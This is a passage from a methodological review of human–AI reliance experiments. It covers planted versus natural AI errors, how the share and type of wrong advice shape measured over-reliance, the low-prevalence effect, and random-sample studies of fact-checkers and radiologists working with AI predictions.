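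In Brunswik's terms, players gave weight to cues with low validity and neglected better ones. That conclusion calls for caution, partly because GPT-4o rated the explanations for understanding, expertise and coherence, and it may have recognised which answers were right. If so, it would probably have rated the explanations that supported them more highly, which wouldn't help a player who doesn't know the answer. The percentages also have different baselines. Because the AIs were right about 59% of the time, always guessing "right" would predict correctness with about 59% accuracy, whereas a coin flip would predict a choice between two explanations 50% of the time.

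The study of features is also correlational. An experienced player who watched recordings of the games and coded the reasons for revised answers found that teams had relied on an AI's explanation in only 4.4% of the decisions analysed. They had used their own knowledge in 33.9% and followed two agreeing AIs in 55%. Quotation marks might predict a team's choice because they tend to appear next to answers the players already recognise.

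The items may also have weakened the cues. People write adversarial questions partly to defeat systems that match keywords, so an explanation that shares many words with the question may be a less reliable sign of a correct answer on these items than on ordinary questions. Players who had learned to trust that cue elsewhere would then seem more gullible than they are.

### Planted errors and the AI's own errors

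One AI in the tournament was given the start of a question about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ. Another AI was asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. It reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong, and answered carbon instead of nitrogen with 93% confidence. A researcher planting errors might not have thought of the first mistake, and might have made the reasoning in the second neater.

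By planting errors, researchers can give one person right advice and another wrong advice on the same item, so any difference in their answers can be attributed to the advice. They can't do this with the AI's own errors. The questions it gets wrong are often harder for people too, so a low score on them may have little to do with the AI. Researchers who plant errors also know exactly where they are, which matters when the right answer is hard to establish.

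The disadvantage of planting errors is that it breaks the usual connection between an error and its warning signs. An AI's own mistakes may come with hesitant wording, a muddled explanation or an unfamiliar topic, and experienced users can learn to notice these. An AI that researchers instruct to defend a wrong answer may defend it as fluently as a right one, which makes the error harder to catch. A planted error can also be too easy to catch, for example if someone changes a diagnosis but leaves a sentence that contradicts it. So no general correction would turn a result for planted errors into one for natural errors.

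*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., OpenAI, 2024) tested whether a model could help people find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. The study used bugs that people had inserted, so that the researchers knew what there was to find, and bugs that ChatGPT had made itself. Human reviewers had already caught these natural bugs, so the sample left out errors that nobody had noticed, which matter most for over-reliance. Natural errors are therefore not necessarily a representative sample.

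The quizbowl study avoids that problem because the researchers had the correct answer to every question and could count every mistake the AIs made. The mistakes occurred naturally, but in response to artificial questions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, makes a related point about an experiment in which radiologists saw suggestions from a made-up AI. According to the review, such a study measures how people respond to what they believe is an AI's advice, and its figures don't carry over directly to a system in use.

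### What these items can establish

A single well-documented failure is enough to refute the claim that such a failure can't happen. The trial in Pakistan showed that wrong AI advice can mislead doctors even when they have had 20 hours of training and are free to ignore it. This conclusion doesn't depend on how the researchers chose the six cases.

Adversarial items can also show which of two interfaces better protects people from a particular kind of error, if researchers randomly assign people to the interfaces. That interface isn't necessarily better overall. Suppose that people using a plain interface follow 90% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice on questions with two possible answers. A warning label reduces these rates to 75% and 40%. On a set where half the advice is wrong, the label raises accuracy from 65% to 67.5%. When the AI is right 90% of the time, the same label lowers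 accuracy from 85% to 73.5%. The label does help people reject wrong advice, as the test found, but when the AI is usually right, they lose more correct answers by rejecting right advice than they gain by rejecting wrong advice.

Neither use of these items shows how often people are misled in practice. The share of all answers on which people are misled in these tests is usually a safe upper limit for real use, because so much of the advice in the tests is wrong. But the share of wrong answers that people accept may be higher in real use, because real users may be in more of a hurry than participants. In the second puzzle experiment, people who used the chatbot at least twice got 20.4% of the puzzles right when it was wrong, and the 30-second limit reduced this to 12.1%. Real errors may also be more convincing than the ones researchers think of.

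Using difficult items to make a test more demanding can even hide harm, because wrong advice from the AI can lower accuracy only where people would have been right without it. In the first puzzle experiment, wrong advice could not have lowered participants' accuracy by more than 45.8 percentage points. On questions that people nearly always get right alone, it could lower accuracy by almost 100 points.

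### When errors are rare and costly

Stress tests are easiest to justify for studying errors that are very rare but do great harm. Suppose a hospital's AI recommends a dangerous dose once in 10,000 answers. A random sample of 400 answers has a 96% chance of containing no such error. To find 30 errors, researchers would need about 300,000 answers, and a doctor would have to review each one. If the researchers instead write 30 dangerous recommendations and mix them with a few hundred ordinary ones, they can run the study in a week.

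Researchers can use the acceptance rate from such an experiment if they also estimate how often the error occurs. If an AI gives doctors a million answers a year and one in 10,000 is a dangerous recommendation, doctors will see about 100 of them. If they accept 60%, as in the experiment, about 60 patients will be affected. An interface that lowers acceptance to 40% would protect 20 of these patients, but a change in 20 of a million cases is far too small to show up in overall accuracy. An experiment with representative items would therefore miss the most important difference between the two interfaces.

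Gor and colleagues give another argument for difficult items, which doesn't depend on how harmful errors are. Questions that favour the AI give people a chance to accept help, and questions that favour people test whether they can resist bad advice. If people and the AI both find every question easy, they agree on nearly all of them, and researchers learn almost nothing about reliance. Koriat's finding that people are more confident when wrong than when right on misleading questions supports the same argument, because it could only be made by including such questions.

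The hospital would still need ordinary cases to find out whether the new interface does any harm. If it makes doctors slower, or makes them reject even a few of the 999,900 recommendations without a dangerous dose, the harm could exceed the benefit to 20 patients. The share of dangerous recommendations that doctors accept at work could also be higher than the experiment's 60%, because doctors who see one in every tenth case will probably start looking for them, while doctors who see one every few years may have stopped checking.

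## Experiments that fix or vary the share of wrong advice

In most reliance experiments, researchers decide that between a fifth and a half of the AI's advice will be wrong and then find items to fit, rather than looking for the AI's worst failures or sampling its answers at random. *Adjust for Trust* used sequences of 30 problems on which the AI was right 71% or 64% of the time. An art task in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) had 24 items, five with wrong advice.

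*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) describes its item selection in unusual detail. Participants matched short biographies to professions with help from an AI that was 89% accurate on its test data. The researchers picked 30 biographies that the AI had got wrong and showed them to 12 volunteers without the AI's answers. They dropped 11 because the volunteers' most common answer was the same as the AI's, and kept 14 of the rest. Each of the 200 participants saw five of these 14, plus 14 biographies that the AI had got right, so the AI was 73.7% accurate on the biographies they saw. The researchers included the 14 correct cases only to make the AI seem reasonably good, and left them out of the analysis.

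Dropping the 11 biographies meant that mistakes people would have made anyway didn't count as reliance. But people are also most likely to miss these errors in ordinary use. The experiment's over-reliance rate therefore covers only mistakes that most people wouldn't make themselves.

### Better judgment or just more agreement?

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, fixed the AI's accuracy at 75% and varied what people saw of its reasoning. They asked 240 people with experience of used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 gave an overall verdict on each car, plus one from the photographs alone and one from the technical details alone. One group saw only the overall verdict. The other groups also saw the two separate verdicts, written explanations, or both.

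People who saw only the overall verdict were right 61.8% of the time, and people who saw everything were right 66.9% of the time. Most of this gain came from people agreeing with the AI more often, which improves accuracy when the AI is right three times out of four. The share of advice they followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4% when the advice was right and from 56.2% to 64.6% when it was wrong. The next table shows the results recalculated for other levels of AI accuracy, assuming that people would respond to right and wrong advice as they did in the experiment.

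| AI accuracy | Right answers, verdict only | Right answers, everything shown | Difference | Right answers from always following the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55.8% | 56.4% | +0.6 points | 50% |
| 75% (actual) | 61.8% | 66.9% | +5.1 points | 75% |
| 90% | 65.4% | 73.2% | +7.8 points | 90% |

When half the advice in the set is wrong, the improvement nearly disappears, shrinking to 0.6 points. With 60 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect differences of about 6 points between two displays. Detecting a 0.6-point difference would have required roughly a hundred times as many people, so the researchers would almost certainly have concluded that the fuller display made no difference.

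That conclusion would have been right about discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong. When half the advice is wrong, accuracy doesn't change if people follow right and wrong advice more often by the same amount. It improves only if they discriminate better. A set of items with half the advice wrong is therefore a good test of discrimination, but a poor guide to how useful a display will be with an AI that is usually right.

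The mix of right and wrong advice also affects what the experiment seems to show about overruling the AI. Across all groups, people overruled right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. Mishra and colleagues conclude that overruling the AI was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one, but this is partly because there was three times as much right advice to overrule. People overruled 28% of the right advice and 39% of the wrong advice. At those rates, most overrulings would have been corrections if half the advice had been wrong.

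Most of the change in behaviour came from cars where the AI reached the same verdict from the photographs and the technical details. When people could see this agreement, they followed more of the right advice (80.0% instead of 70.8%) and overruled less of the wrong advice (25.0% instead of 37.5%). Seeing that the two verdicts disagreed had almost no effect on behaviour. With advice that was 75% accurate, showing the agreement raised the share of right answers on these cars by 3.8 points. If the advice had been only 50% accurate, the same behaviour would have lowered that share by about 1.7 points.

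Mishra and colleagues describe people as treating agreement between the AI's separate verdicts as proof that it was right. Agreement was uninformative in this experiment because the researchers chose items so that the AI was 75% accurate whether or not its verdicts agreed. This let them isolate the effect of the display. In real use, agreement may well be a sign that the AI is right, and participants had no feedback from which to learn that these cars were different. As Brunswik would have expected, a habit that may be sensible elsewhere looked like a mistake after the researchers removed the usual correlation between agreement and accuracy.

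Accuracy also depended heavily on the car. The statistical model implies that typical accuracy ranged from roughly 40% on fairly hard cars to 80% on fairly easy ones, while participants hardly differed beyond what chance would produce. Only 16 of the 64 cars came with wrong advice, so all the experiment's findings about catching errors depend on those 16.

### Who does well depends on the mix

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, and four of the seven that counted towards the results were wrong. Among the participants who had completed an earlier survey about AI, sceptics were more accurate than enthusiasts. Beck and colleagues suggest that employers should consider such attitudes when choosing people to review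 AI output.

However, scepticism is bound to look good when most suggestions are wrong, and the sceptics also rejected more of the right ones. Suppose a sceptic rejects 70% of wrong suggestions and 20% of right ones, while an enthusiast rejects 55% and 10%. With four wrong suggestions out of seven, the sceptic handles 74% correctly and the enthusiast 70%. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the sceptic handles 79% correctly and the enthusiast 86.5%. An employer who followed the advice to prefer sceptics could end up with worse reviewers.

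*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* gives direct evidence of this trade-off. In its art task, wrong advice lowered people's accuracy from 51.2% to 34.0%. People who did better on the five items with wrong advice tended to do worse on the 19 with right advice (a correlation of −0.42). In a dermatology task for professionals, wrong advice lowered accuracy by only 7.1 points. But the professionals made less use of right advice, with a relative AI reliance of 10%, compared with 31% in the art task. The two tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the professionals would have ranked as better users of AI on a test made up only of wrong advice.

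### Do people respond to the error rate?

To find out whether behaviour stays the same when the AI's accuracy changes, as these recalculations assume, researchers have to vary the error rate.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI to draw a diagram from written instructions. One, three or five of the attempts failed, depending on the group. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The auction rules made it best for participants to bid what the chance was worth to them.

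| Failures in ten demonstrations | Average bid | Bid if the AI kept succeeding at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column is calculated for someone who expects the AI to succeed as often as in the demonstrations and cares only about average winnings. Bids fell as the error rate rose, but by 6 cents instead of 20. The low bids are not necessarily a mistake, because people may have doubted their ability to write the instructions or disliked the risk. Still, a fivefold increase in the error rate reduced bids by less than a quarter. Whether the AI had failed on simple or complicated diagrams made no significant difference, although Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on simple ones to put people off more.

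The experiment measured how willing people were to use the AI, not how well they caught its mistakes. Someone can lower their bid after seeing errors and still accept whatever the AI produces when they use it.

In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers tested more directly whether people accept advice. They gave 135 people 192 blurred or distorted pictures to sort into 16 categories, with help from one of three AIs. One AI was less accurate than people, one about as accurate and one more accurate. Participants answered, saw the advice, answered again and then learned the right answer.

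Half of the participants also saw how confident the AI was. With the best AI, this raised the odds of a right final answer by 14% and lowered the odds of switching by 30%. With the worst AI, it lowered the odds of a right answer by 23% and raised the odds of switching by 56%. Testing only one of these AIs would have led to a conclusion about confidence displays that was wrong for the other. Accuracy itself may not have caused the difference, because the worst AI's confidence ratings were also the least trustworthy. Swapping one AI for another to vary accuracy usually changes other things as well.

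On average, people improved after seeing advice from each of the three AIs, including the one that performed worse than they did. This is hard to reconcile with a rule of thumb from automation research, cited in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, that an aid may do more harm than good when its reliability is below 70–75%. Many reliance experiments use an AI in or near this range. But the break-even accuracy varies by task, and it was only about 49% in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed.

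Experiments can also change only what people believe about the AI's accuracy. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, did this in a task where people decided whether two photographs showed the same face. The AI was right about 93% of the time throughout, but in different rounds participants read that it was 95% accurate, read that it was 70% accurate, or read nothing about its accuracy. Its advice helped most when they read nothing. In another experiment, the researchers varied how many of the pairs showed two different people. This didn't affect overall performance, but it biased people's answers towards one verdict.

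Kokje and colleagues also describe an earlier face-matching study by Carragher and Hancock, which used two AIs with very different accuracy. Participants relied more on the more accurate one, even though nobody had told them which it was. But they adjusted only partly, and still did much worse when the advice was wrong. This fits the wider finding that people accept more advice from automation they judge to be more reliable, summarized in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024).

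So how often people follow advice isn't constant, at least when they can tell how good the AI is. If an AI becomes more accurate and its users notice, they will probably follow more of both its right and its wrong advice. A recalculation from a set in which half the advice was wrong would then underestimate both the gain from right advice and the loss from wrong advice. The net effect could be higher or lower than predicted, but with a very accurate AI it would more likely be higher, because nearly all the advice that people newly accept would be right.

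### Early errors and feedback

People can respond to an error rate only if they notice errors. In the emissions study, Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong, so 40% of the ten suggestions were wrong for one group and 70% for the other. The two groups handled the remaining seven suggestions almost identically. With 2,784 participants, the experiment should have detected any large effect.

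Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may have arrived with firm beliefs about AI, or may have judged each suggestion on its own. Many may also not have realized that the first three suggestions were wrong, since they apparently received no feedback, and so would have had no reason to trust the next one less.

Feedback may explain why a face-matching experiment by Fysh and Bindemann had a different result. According to Kokje and colleagues, participants first completed a round in which the AI made no mistakes, and they received feedback on their own performance. Afterwards they relied on the AI more and accepted more of its errors. The two experiments differ in too many ways to prove that feedback was the cause, but a good record could plausibly build trust only when people can see it.

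The cases on which people get feedback can also affect how they judge other cases. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images for a chance of a reward. Some images come with feedback and count towards the reward, and others don't. In every group, 20% of the images without feedback showed a cancerous type of blood cell. Among the images with feedback, the share was 20% in some groups and 50% in others. People in the 50% groups missed fewer cancerous cells in the images without feedback.

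Participants in this experiment did not judge AI advice, but the results suggest a risk for reliance experiments with practice trials. If half the advice in the practice trials is wrong, participants may stay unusually alert throughout the main test, even if that test has a realistic error rate.

### Rare errors

Most evidence that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare comes from older research on automation and visual search. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* recounts work by Parasuraman and others on complacency, in which people who supervise highly reliable systems come to trust them too much and monitor them too little. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people detected more of an automated system's failures when it was less reliable. Even then, they detected fewer problems than people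 who did the whole task by hand.

Monitoring less is sometimes reasonable. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes models in which people weigh the likely benefit of checking against its drawbacks. Suppose that checking an answer takes one minute and always reveals an error, while an undetected error wastes 20 minutes. Checking then saves time only if more than 5% of answers are wrong. Someone who stops checking an AI that is wrong 2% of the time will accept all its errors but save time overall.

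However, people also miss rare things when they are looking for them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar results for airport security staff and for drivers watching for hazards.

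People often miss rare targets even when they are told how rare the targets are. Epping and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which students knew that only 10% of the blood cells were cancerous, and still missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. A majority vote among seven students missed even more, because voting helps only when individuals are right more than half the time. Employers therefore can't assume that adding reviewers will make up for each reviewer's tendency to miss rare errors.

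An AI's wrong answer is a kind of rare target for the person checking it. Suppose people checked 10,000 AI answers and missed errors at the same rates as participants in Wolfe's experiment missed targets.

| | Half the answers wrong | 1% wrong | 1% wrong, if people had stayed as alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 5,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Share missed | 7% | 30% | 7% |
| Wrong answers missed | 350 | 30 | 7 |

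Each error is four times as likely to get through when errors are rare, but the total that get through falls from 350 to 30. If an AI is wrong less than 3.5% of the time, fewer errors must get through than with the AI that is wrong half the time, even if people miss every error the more accurate AI makes. The total would return to 350 only if people used the more accurate AI for nearly twelve times as many answers, which could happen because people may give a reliable AI far more work.

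The last column shows what a researcher would predict from the half-wrong set by assuming that behaviour stays the same. The prediction of 7 missed errors is far closer to 30 than to the 350 in the original set, but still too low by a factor of four. That gap would matter a great deal if each missed error could kill someone.

The comparison with AI advice is loose, because a wrong answer, unlike a weapon in a suitcase, may look exactly like a right one, and because people who check an AI also see its opinion. People in the search studies also raised fewer false alarms when targets were rare. With AI advice, this would mean that people reject fewer right answers when wrong ones are rare, which would partly make up for the extra wrong answers they accept.

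Researchers have had little success in getting people to notice rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, including having two people search together and forcing people to slow down. Only adding short bursts of trials with common targets and feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared searches in which 10% or 50% of trials had a target, and attributed most of the missed rare targets to mind wandering. If that is also true of people checking AI answers, an experiment with frequent errors may keep participants more attentive than people are at work.

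### Long sessions

Participants' attention may also fade because the experiment is long and dull. *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) notes that many of the studies that found over-reliance had participants complete 20 to 50 similar tasks. Zhang and colleagues suspected that this made participants complacent.

In one experiment, 47 people matched 50 biographies to professions in ten blocks of five. The AI gave wrong advice exactly once per block, so the researchers could track over-reliance through the session. It rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, from a little over 45% to around 60%. People also spent less time on each biography as the session went on. The blocks came in random order, so the later errors weren't systematically harder to spot.

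Over-reliance may have risen because participants became tired or bored, or because they came to trust the AI more. To separate these explanations, the researchers had some participants do one block at a time, with at least an hour between blocks. The breaks should have helped if fatigue was the cause, but they had no clear benefit. Among participants who worked in short sessions, over-reliance stopped rising in the group that saw no explanations of the AI's answers but kept rising in the group that saw them. With only about 12 people in each group, such differences could easily be noise. Participants also complained about the number of sessions, so the short sessions may have been just as tedious as the long one.

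To show each person 20 wrong answers, a researcher needs 40 items if half the advice is wrong, but 400 if 5% is wrong. In the first face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues, people judged 192 pairs of photographs but saw only ten or eleven pieces of wrong advice. With a realistically low error rate, researchers may therefore have to choose between very long sessions and very few errors per person. They can keep sessions short by recruiting more people and giving each of them fewer items. Long sessions can be realistic for content moderators, who may check AI verdicts all day, but not for people who only occasionally ask a chatbot a question.

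### Which errors, not just how many

Two sets of items with the same share of wrong advice can produce very different results. von Felten and colleagues built two AIs to diagnose colds, influenza and dengue fever from invented patient records. They trained one on equal numbers of each disease and the other mostly on dengue, so its mistakes leaned towards dengue. In general tests, the first was 81.9% accurate and the second 73.2%. The researchers then showed 46 people 60 diagnoses from each AI, 30 right and 30 wrong, so both were 50% accurate in the experiment.

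| | Balanced AI | AI leaning towards dengue |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the cases shown | 50% | 50% |
| Relative AI reliance | 55% | 12% |
| Relative self-reliance | 58% | 75% |

Participants were better at resisting wrong advice from the AI that leaned towards dengue, but they also ignored nearly all its correct advice. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the pattern and began to disregard its advice. This is plausible, because the instructions had told participants that dengue was very rare and that Europe had reported only six locally acquired cases.

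But the cases in the experiment didn't match the instructions. Dengue was as common as a cold in the balanced set and even more common in the other set. Participants who believed the instructions had good reason to reject a diagnosis of dengue, but whenever that diagnosis was right, rejecting it lowered the measured relative AI reliance, which was 12%. A set that matched the instructions would have contained almost no dengue, so rejecting the diagnosis would nearly always have been correct.

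Advice on earlier cases also affected the first answers people gave on later cases, before they saw the AI's advice. Participants working with the dengue-leaning AI chose dengue more and more often in their first answers as they went through the cases. Relative reliance measures treat the first answer as what the person would have thought without the AI, which may no longer be true after dozens of cases with the same AI.

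Whether a safeguard appears to work can also depend on how hard the errors are to spot. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues used errors of varying difficulty and tested whether highlighting the words behind the AI's answer reduced over-reliance. The highlights reduced it on the easy items but not on the hard ones, where they may even have increased it. A study with only easy or only hard errors would have missed this difference.

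Beck and colleagues show most clearly how much the type of error matters. They planted several kinds of error in the emissions figures, all of which their earlier work had found in the output of language models. Participants caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they had to understand the rules for what counts as a company's emissions to recognize. With the same share of wrong suggestions, the researchers could have reported an over-reliance rate of 18% by planting only typing errors, or 69% by planting only errors about the rules.

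## Experiments on random samples of cases

Researchers who draw an AI's answers at random don't have to decide which kinds of error to include. Suppose 60% of an AI's errors in reading company reports are mistyped numbers, 30% are numbers from the wrong year or category, and 10% come from misapplying the rules on emissions. At the rates Beck and colleagues measured, people would accept about 18% of the first kind, 23% of the second and 69% of the third, or 25% of all the errors. A large random sample would give roughly this figure without anyone sorting the errors first, because each kind would make up about the same share of the errors in the sample as it does of all the AI's errors.

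A random sample also preserves the links between the AI's errors and other features of a case, such as how hard the case is for people and how confident the AI sounds. Researchers can estimate the average effect for the population they drew from and calculate a margin of error.

### Checking facts with a calibrated AI

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people whether statements from FEVEROUS were true or false. FEVEROUS is a research database of about 80,000 statements that annotators wrote from Wikipedia text and tables. The researchers removed statements with language errors, too little evidence or answers that change over time, such as a person's age. This left 41,969 statements, of which 65.4% were true. In the first stage, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements drawn at random from these.

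For each statement, participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates, so about 70% of the statements marked 70% were true. Participants knew the estimates were calibrated and could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each right answer and saw the correct answer after each statement. They therefore had enough information to work out the best decision. Hullman and colleagues found that studies of this kind rarely give participants that much information.

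Participants were right 73.5% of the time, and would have been right 73.3% of the time if they had always followed the AI. These figures are close only because participants did better than the AI on some statements and worse on others. When the AI estimated a 50% chance that a statement was true, following it was no better than guessing, but participants were right 62% of the time. When its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, participants did worse than if they had followed it. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when its estimate was 50%.

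In a second stage, about 2,000 new participants judged some statements without AI help. For other statements, they saw a probability of 24%, 57% or 81%, depending on whether the AI rated the statement as likely false, uncertain or likely true.

| AI's view of the statement | People without AI | People shown the AI's view | Always following the AI's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely false (24%) | 61% right | 73% right | 76% right |
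| Uncertain (57%) | 64% right | about 64% right | 57% right |
| Likely true (81%) | 74% right | 78% right | 81% right |

The AI helped most with statements it rated as likely false, and made almost no difference when its estimates were uncertain. People still did slightly worse than they would have by following its confident estimates, mainly because they trusted their own research too much. When first-stage participants said a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight people gave to the AI would add 0.1.

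### Predicting the results of untested designs

The first stage gave the researchers a curve showing how often people are right at each probability the AI might display. They used it to predict the results of other ways of combining people and AI. To do this, they assumed that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. The prediction for a new design is then an average:

predicted accuracy = sum of (share of statements shown with probability *x*) × (people's accuracy at *x*)

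For example, people without AI help know only that about 65% of the statements are true, so their predicted accuracy is the curve's value at 65%, which is 67.3%. If the AI decides some statements by itself, its known accuracy on those replaces the value from the curve. This calculation is a finer version of the earlier formula for the net effect of advice, with a separate term for each level of AI confidence instead of one for right advice and one for wrong.

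The second stage tested five designs. The first simply repeated the original experiment, so the figure in its "predicted" column is the first-stage result.

| Design | Predicted | Found |
|---|---|---|
| People see the AI's probability for every statement | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People see one of three probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People get no AI help | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
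| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 points of the result. The two designs in which the AI made some of the decisions were easier to predict, because the AI decided roughly half of the statements and the researchers already knew its accuracy on them. The method did less well on the basic question of how much AI advice helps people who make every decision themselves, predicting a gain of 6.2 points when the actual gain was 3.5.

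Part of the gap came from the first design, where the new participants did a little worse than the original ones. The rest probably arose because statements the AI is confident about are also easier for people. The curve's value at 65% comes from statements the AI was unsure about, which are harder than average. People without AI help judged the whole range, including the easy statements, so they did better than predicted.

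In an August 2026 update, Agarwal and colleagues used the same curve to estimate how accurate people would be with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model at the time. On a random sample of 5,000 of the statements, Sol with web search was right 86.4% of the time. People who saw its probabilities would be right an estimated 83.0% of the time, less often than Sol alone. The same method gives 74.1% for people who see GPT-4o's probabilities, slightly above the 73.3% for GPT-4o alone.

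The estimate for Sol is less certain than the other predictions because the second stage never changed the AI. Sol is confident about far more statements than GPT-4o was. People who repeatedly saw confident estimates prove correct might learn to follow them more closely, in which case 83.0% is too low.

### Radiologists and real patients

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran a similar experiment with 227 radiologists and X-rays from 324 patients of Stanford University's healthcare system. Most of the radiologists read 60 randomly assigned cases, 15 in each of four conditions. They saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Radiologists in two smaller groups read each of their cases both with and without the AI's predictions, so the researchers could see how the predictions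 changed a radiologist's assessment.

The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier that gives the probability of various chest conditions. It ranked patients more accurately than 78% of the radiologists did. When the radiologists could see its predictions, their own estimates moved about 18% closer to them. But on average the radiologists became no more accurate, whereas seeing the patient's history reduced their error by 4%.

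This average of roughly zero combines benefit and harm. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and hurt when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and hurt those who were confident that a patient was healthy. The average is specific to this set of patients, so the same radiologists using the same software might benefit at a hospital where the AI was more often confident.

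Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes in how the radiologists combined the AI's predictions with their own judgment. The first was giving the AI too little weight. On a scale where 1 means using evidence at full strength, the radiologists gave their own reading a weight of 0.88 and the AI's prediction 0.26. The weights apply to the logarithm of the odds, so a prediction that should multiply the odds of disease by 4 would multiply them by only 4^0.26, or about 1.4.

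The second mistake was a form of correlation neglect. The radiologists treated the AI as an independent opinion, although it had examined the same X-ray. Suppose 15% of patients have a condition and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance of having it. By itself, that is a reason to suspect disease. But if the radiologist has already seen a shadow on the image, and the AI usually gives about 60% for shadows like that, its 30% is a reason to doubt the diagnosis. A radiologist who takes it as further support will raise their estimate when they should lower it.

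To see how much this mattered, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how far each prediction should have moved the radiologist. They compared that estimate with how far the prediction would move someone who treated it as an independent opinion. In the next table, error is the distance between the radiologist's probability and the correct answer, which is 1 if the condition is present and 0 if it is absent. The average error across the experiment was 0.22.

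| Taken as an independent opinion, the prediction points | Share of readings | Change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| the right way, and no further than it should | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| the right way, but too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The three changes almost cancel out when weighted by their shares. The sorting is only as reliable as the model used to produce it, but the pattern is hard to explain by underweighting alone. A radiologist who only gave the AI too little weight would still gain from it, though less than they could.

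Planting errors at random would have broken the connection between the AI's answers and the image, and would probably have hidden the second mistake.

The fact-checkers made different mistakes, giving the AI's estimates a weight of 0.8 and their own information a weight of 1.6 on the same scale. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may overestimate themselves but be more open to advice. This is only a guess, because there was one experiment with each group and the tasks were very different.

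### Random draws from a hand-picked pool

Some researchers randomize part of the selection and control the rest. The science task in *Adjust for Trust* started with a set of more than 7,000 school exam questions. The researchers picked 39 that were challenging but free of jargon, and kept only the right answer and the most plausible wrong one for each. They then drew ten random sequences of 30 problems for each version of the experiment and assigned each participant to one sequence.

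They also left the AI's mistakes to chance. For each problem, a computer picked a confidence level between 50% and 95%, then made the simulated AI right with that probability. The expected accuracy was 72.5%, and the actual accuracy across the sequences was 71%. In an overconfident version, the AI was right less often than its stated confidence implied, with an accuracy of 64%.

Using ten sequences protects the results against an unlucky draw. In a single sequence of 30 questions, the AI's accuracy could easily have been 60% or 85% by chance, and one very tempting wrong answer could have affected every participant. But more sequences can't make up for a narrow pool of questions. Unless questions repeated within a sequence, each one contained 30 of the same 39, so the sequences differed mostly in which questions the AI got wrong.

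Unlike a real AI's mistakes, these were also no more likely on hard questions than on easy ones. The 71% figure applies to the simulation, and the over-reliance rates apply to questions the researchers chose because they were difficult.

The researchers checked whether their main finding depended on simulating the AI's errors. In the simulation, people made better decisions if the AI explained its answer when their trust was low and gave reasons for doubt when their trust was high. The researchers repeated this test with Llama 3.1, a real language model that made its own mistakes. At times of low or high trust, these additions raised accuracy from 58.4% to 67.8%. The benefit therefore didn't depend on simulated errors, although the questions came from the same source.

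### Who was better on the items?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations. Many readers took this as evidence that people and AI work badly together.

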